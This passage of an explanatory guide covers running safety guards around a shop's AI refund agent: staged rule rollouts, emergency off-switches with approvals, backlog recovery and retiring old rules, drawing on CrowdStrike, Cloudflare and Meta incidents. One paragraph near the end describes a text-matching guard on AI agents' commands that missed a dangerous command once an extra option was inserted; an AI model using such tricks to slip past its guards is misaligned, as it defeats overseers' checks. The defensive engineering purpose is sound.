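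Earlier rules of the same type had worked for months, but none had used this input, so their clean record was no evidence about it. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, starting with its own staff, and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did not stage rule updates, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but the number of Falcon installations online did not return to roughly 99% of its earlier level until about 29 July.

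CrowdStrike has since made Falcon check the length of the list before reading it. It also now tests every new rule before release and sends rules out in stages. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later*, Falcon can also detect that a machine is crashing repeatedly and move it into a safe mode. Customers may delay rule updates, but heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out that doing so also delays Falcon's ability to recognise the newest attacks.

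### Releasing a rule update

Before releasing a rule file, the shop should load it into a copy of the real guard and run the test items, because a separate validator can contain the same wrong assumption as the file, as CrowdStrike's did. The guard should also check each file at loading, even though the shop's own software wrote it. Cloudflare now treats its internally generated files as cautiously as files from users.

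The next step is to release the update to a small share of traffic and wait. If the shop sends 1% of refunds through the new rules, about ten a day will pass through them, and a rule that blocks everything will show up on the first day. But only one unsafe refund will reach them every 50 days, so the shop will learn almost nothing about misses from the trial. It should therefore send probes through the new version at every stage.

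A small share of traffic can still reach every machine. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests changes to its recommendation system by replaying real requests, some of which reach services that also handle users' requests. In one case, a malformed request disabled the machine that received it until someone restarted the machine. Even a few such requests, spread over many machines, could disable them all. Meta therefore restricts some experiments to a fixed group of machines. The shop should similarly apply new rules to one machine first, rather than to 1% of requests across every machine.

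Meta also uses monitors that cancel an experiment when a service becomes unhealthy. Each monitor ignores an initial warm-up period and then waits for several bad readings in a row, so that a brief fluctuation does not end the test. If the warm-up lasts five minutes and the monitor needs three bad readings a minute apart, it cannot act before the seventh minute. As Nadgowda and colleagues acknowledge, these monitors limit how long a fault lasts but cannot prevent an instant one. A rule file that crashes the guard on loading does its damage before the monitor can act, so the size of the first group matters more than the speed of the monitor.

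Each machine should keep the old version so it can reload it without a download. Cloudflare now reverses a bad configuration release automatically and sends some changes to its free customers first. The shop has no free customers, but it could start with low-value orders. Urgent rules against a new attack can go through the same stages in minutes instead of days.

### Switching a guard off in an emergency

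Sometimes staff need to turn a guard off, for example because it blocks every customer and nobody can repair it quickly. The off switch is also software and can fail. In a second post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage on 5 December 2025 that began with such a switch. While responding to a security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, engineers turned off an internal testing tool they did not need. They had used the switch successfully in earlier incidents, but never on the type of rule that ran this tool. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the rule's result, found nothing and returned errors. The change reached the whole network within seconds. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic.

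Staff may also be unable to use a switch when they need it. During both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems blocked engineers from the tools they needed for the repair. In November, many customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used a bot check that was also down. Only a handful of employees could use the company's "break glass" procedures, which give staff extra access in an emergency. Cloudflare has since built backup access routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026.

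The shop has to make its switch easy to reach without inviting abuse. It could require two named members of staff to approve each use, with enough people on the list that two are always available. Their login should not depend on the agent or its guards. Turning the classifier off should make its verdict "unknown", not "allow", so that lookups continue and refunds wait. Letting refunds go ahead as well should require a separate approval and a cap on the total.

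Each override should end automatically unless staff renew it, because a forgotten override can do as much damage as a silent failure. Its record should show who approved it and why, which guard and actions it covers, when it ends and how many actions went through unscreened. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had worked around it, including who approved emergency changes, what people had set up "just for now", and whether anyone planned to undo it.

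### Restoring service

Repairing the guard may cause a second outage. When Cloudflare restored its bot-detection file in November, its customer dashboard slowed down again for about 50 minutes because so many people tried to log in at once and their software retried failed attempts. Cloudflare's debugging systems had also added to the load by using a lot of computing power to record each failure. The shop should therefore keep its record of each "unknown" verdict short.

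The shop can estimate how long its backlog will take to clear. Suppose the classifier can check 100 items a minute and normal traffic uses 69. An eight-hour outage would leave about 33,000 items unchecked. At the spare 31 checks a minute, the classifier would need about 18 hours to clear them all. But only about 333 refunds are waiting. If each has five pieces of unchecked text in its conversation, the classifier can check those first, in about 54 minutes, and then do the remaining lookups.

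Staff should send test requests through the repaired guard before the wrapper starts releasing queued refunds a few at a time. The wrapper should also group the queued requests by order number before releasing any, because customers who wrote several times during the outage may have several requests for the same refund.

### Rules that outlast their purpose

After an incident, the natural repair is to add a rule. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tracked repairs over six weeks in a personal collection of files that three AI agent tools edited daily. It recorded 118 agent failures. After a fix, the same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not recur for at least a week in eight. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, mostly because the fix was less than a week old, so the true recurrence rate could be anywhere from 33% to 93%. In 57 cases, the fix only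 corrected the affected file and added no rule or check, so a repeat was not surprising.

Some rules caused new problems. One guard searched the agents' commands for dangerous text, such as a command that discards unsaved work. It blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, then raised the same false alarm weeks later. It also missed the real command when an agent put an extra option in the middle. Both errors occurred because the guard matched text instead of working out what the command would do. The study shows that an old rule can keep causing the same error, but not how often, because it gives no overall false alarm rate.

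Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also replayed five of the failures on a newer model, three times each with the fix and three times without it. The model completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the old failure did not recur even without the fix. This is weak evidence for removing the fixes, because a failure that still happened 63% of the time would have a 5% chance of not appearing in three runs. In one of the three tasks, the agent never attempted the dangerous command, so the replay could not show whether the guard was still needed.

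The study recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and retesting the rule from time to time. The 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so the shop could afford to run many more whenever it changes its primary model. It should use the results mainly to retire rules that guard against the model's recurring mistakes. A better model may stop proposing £3,000 refunds by mistake, but attackers will still ask for them, so the refund limit should stay even if it hasn't blocked anything for a year.
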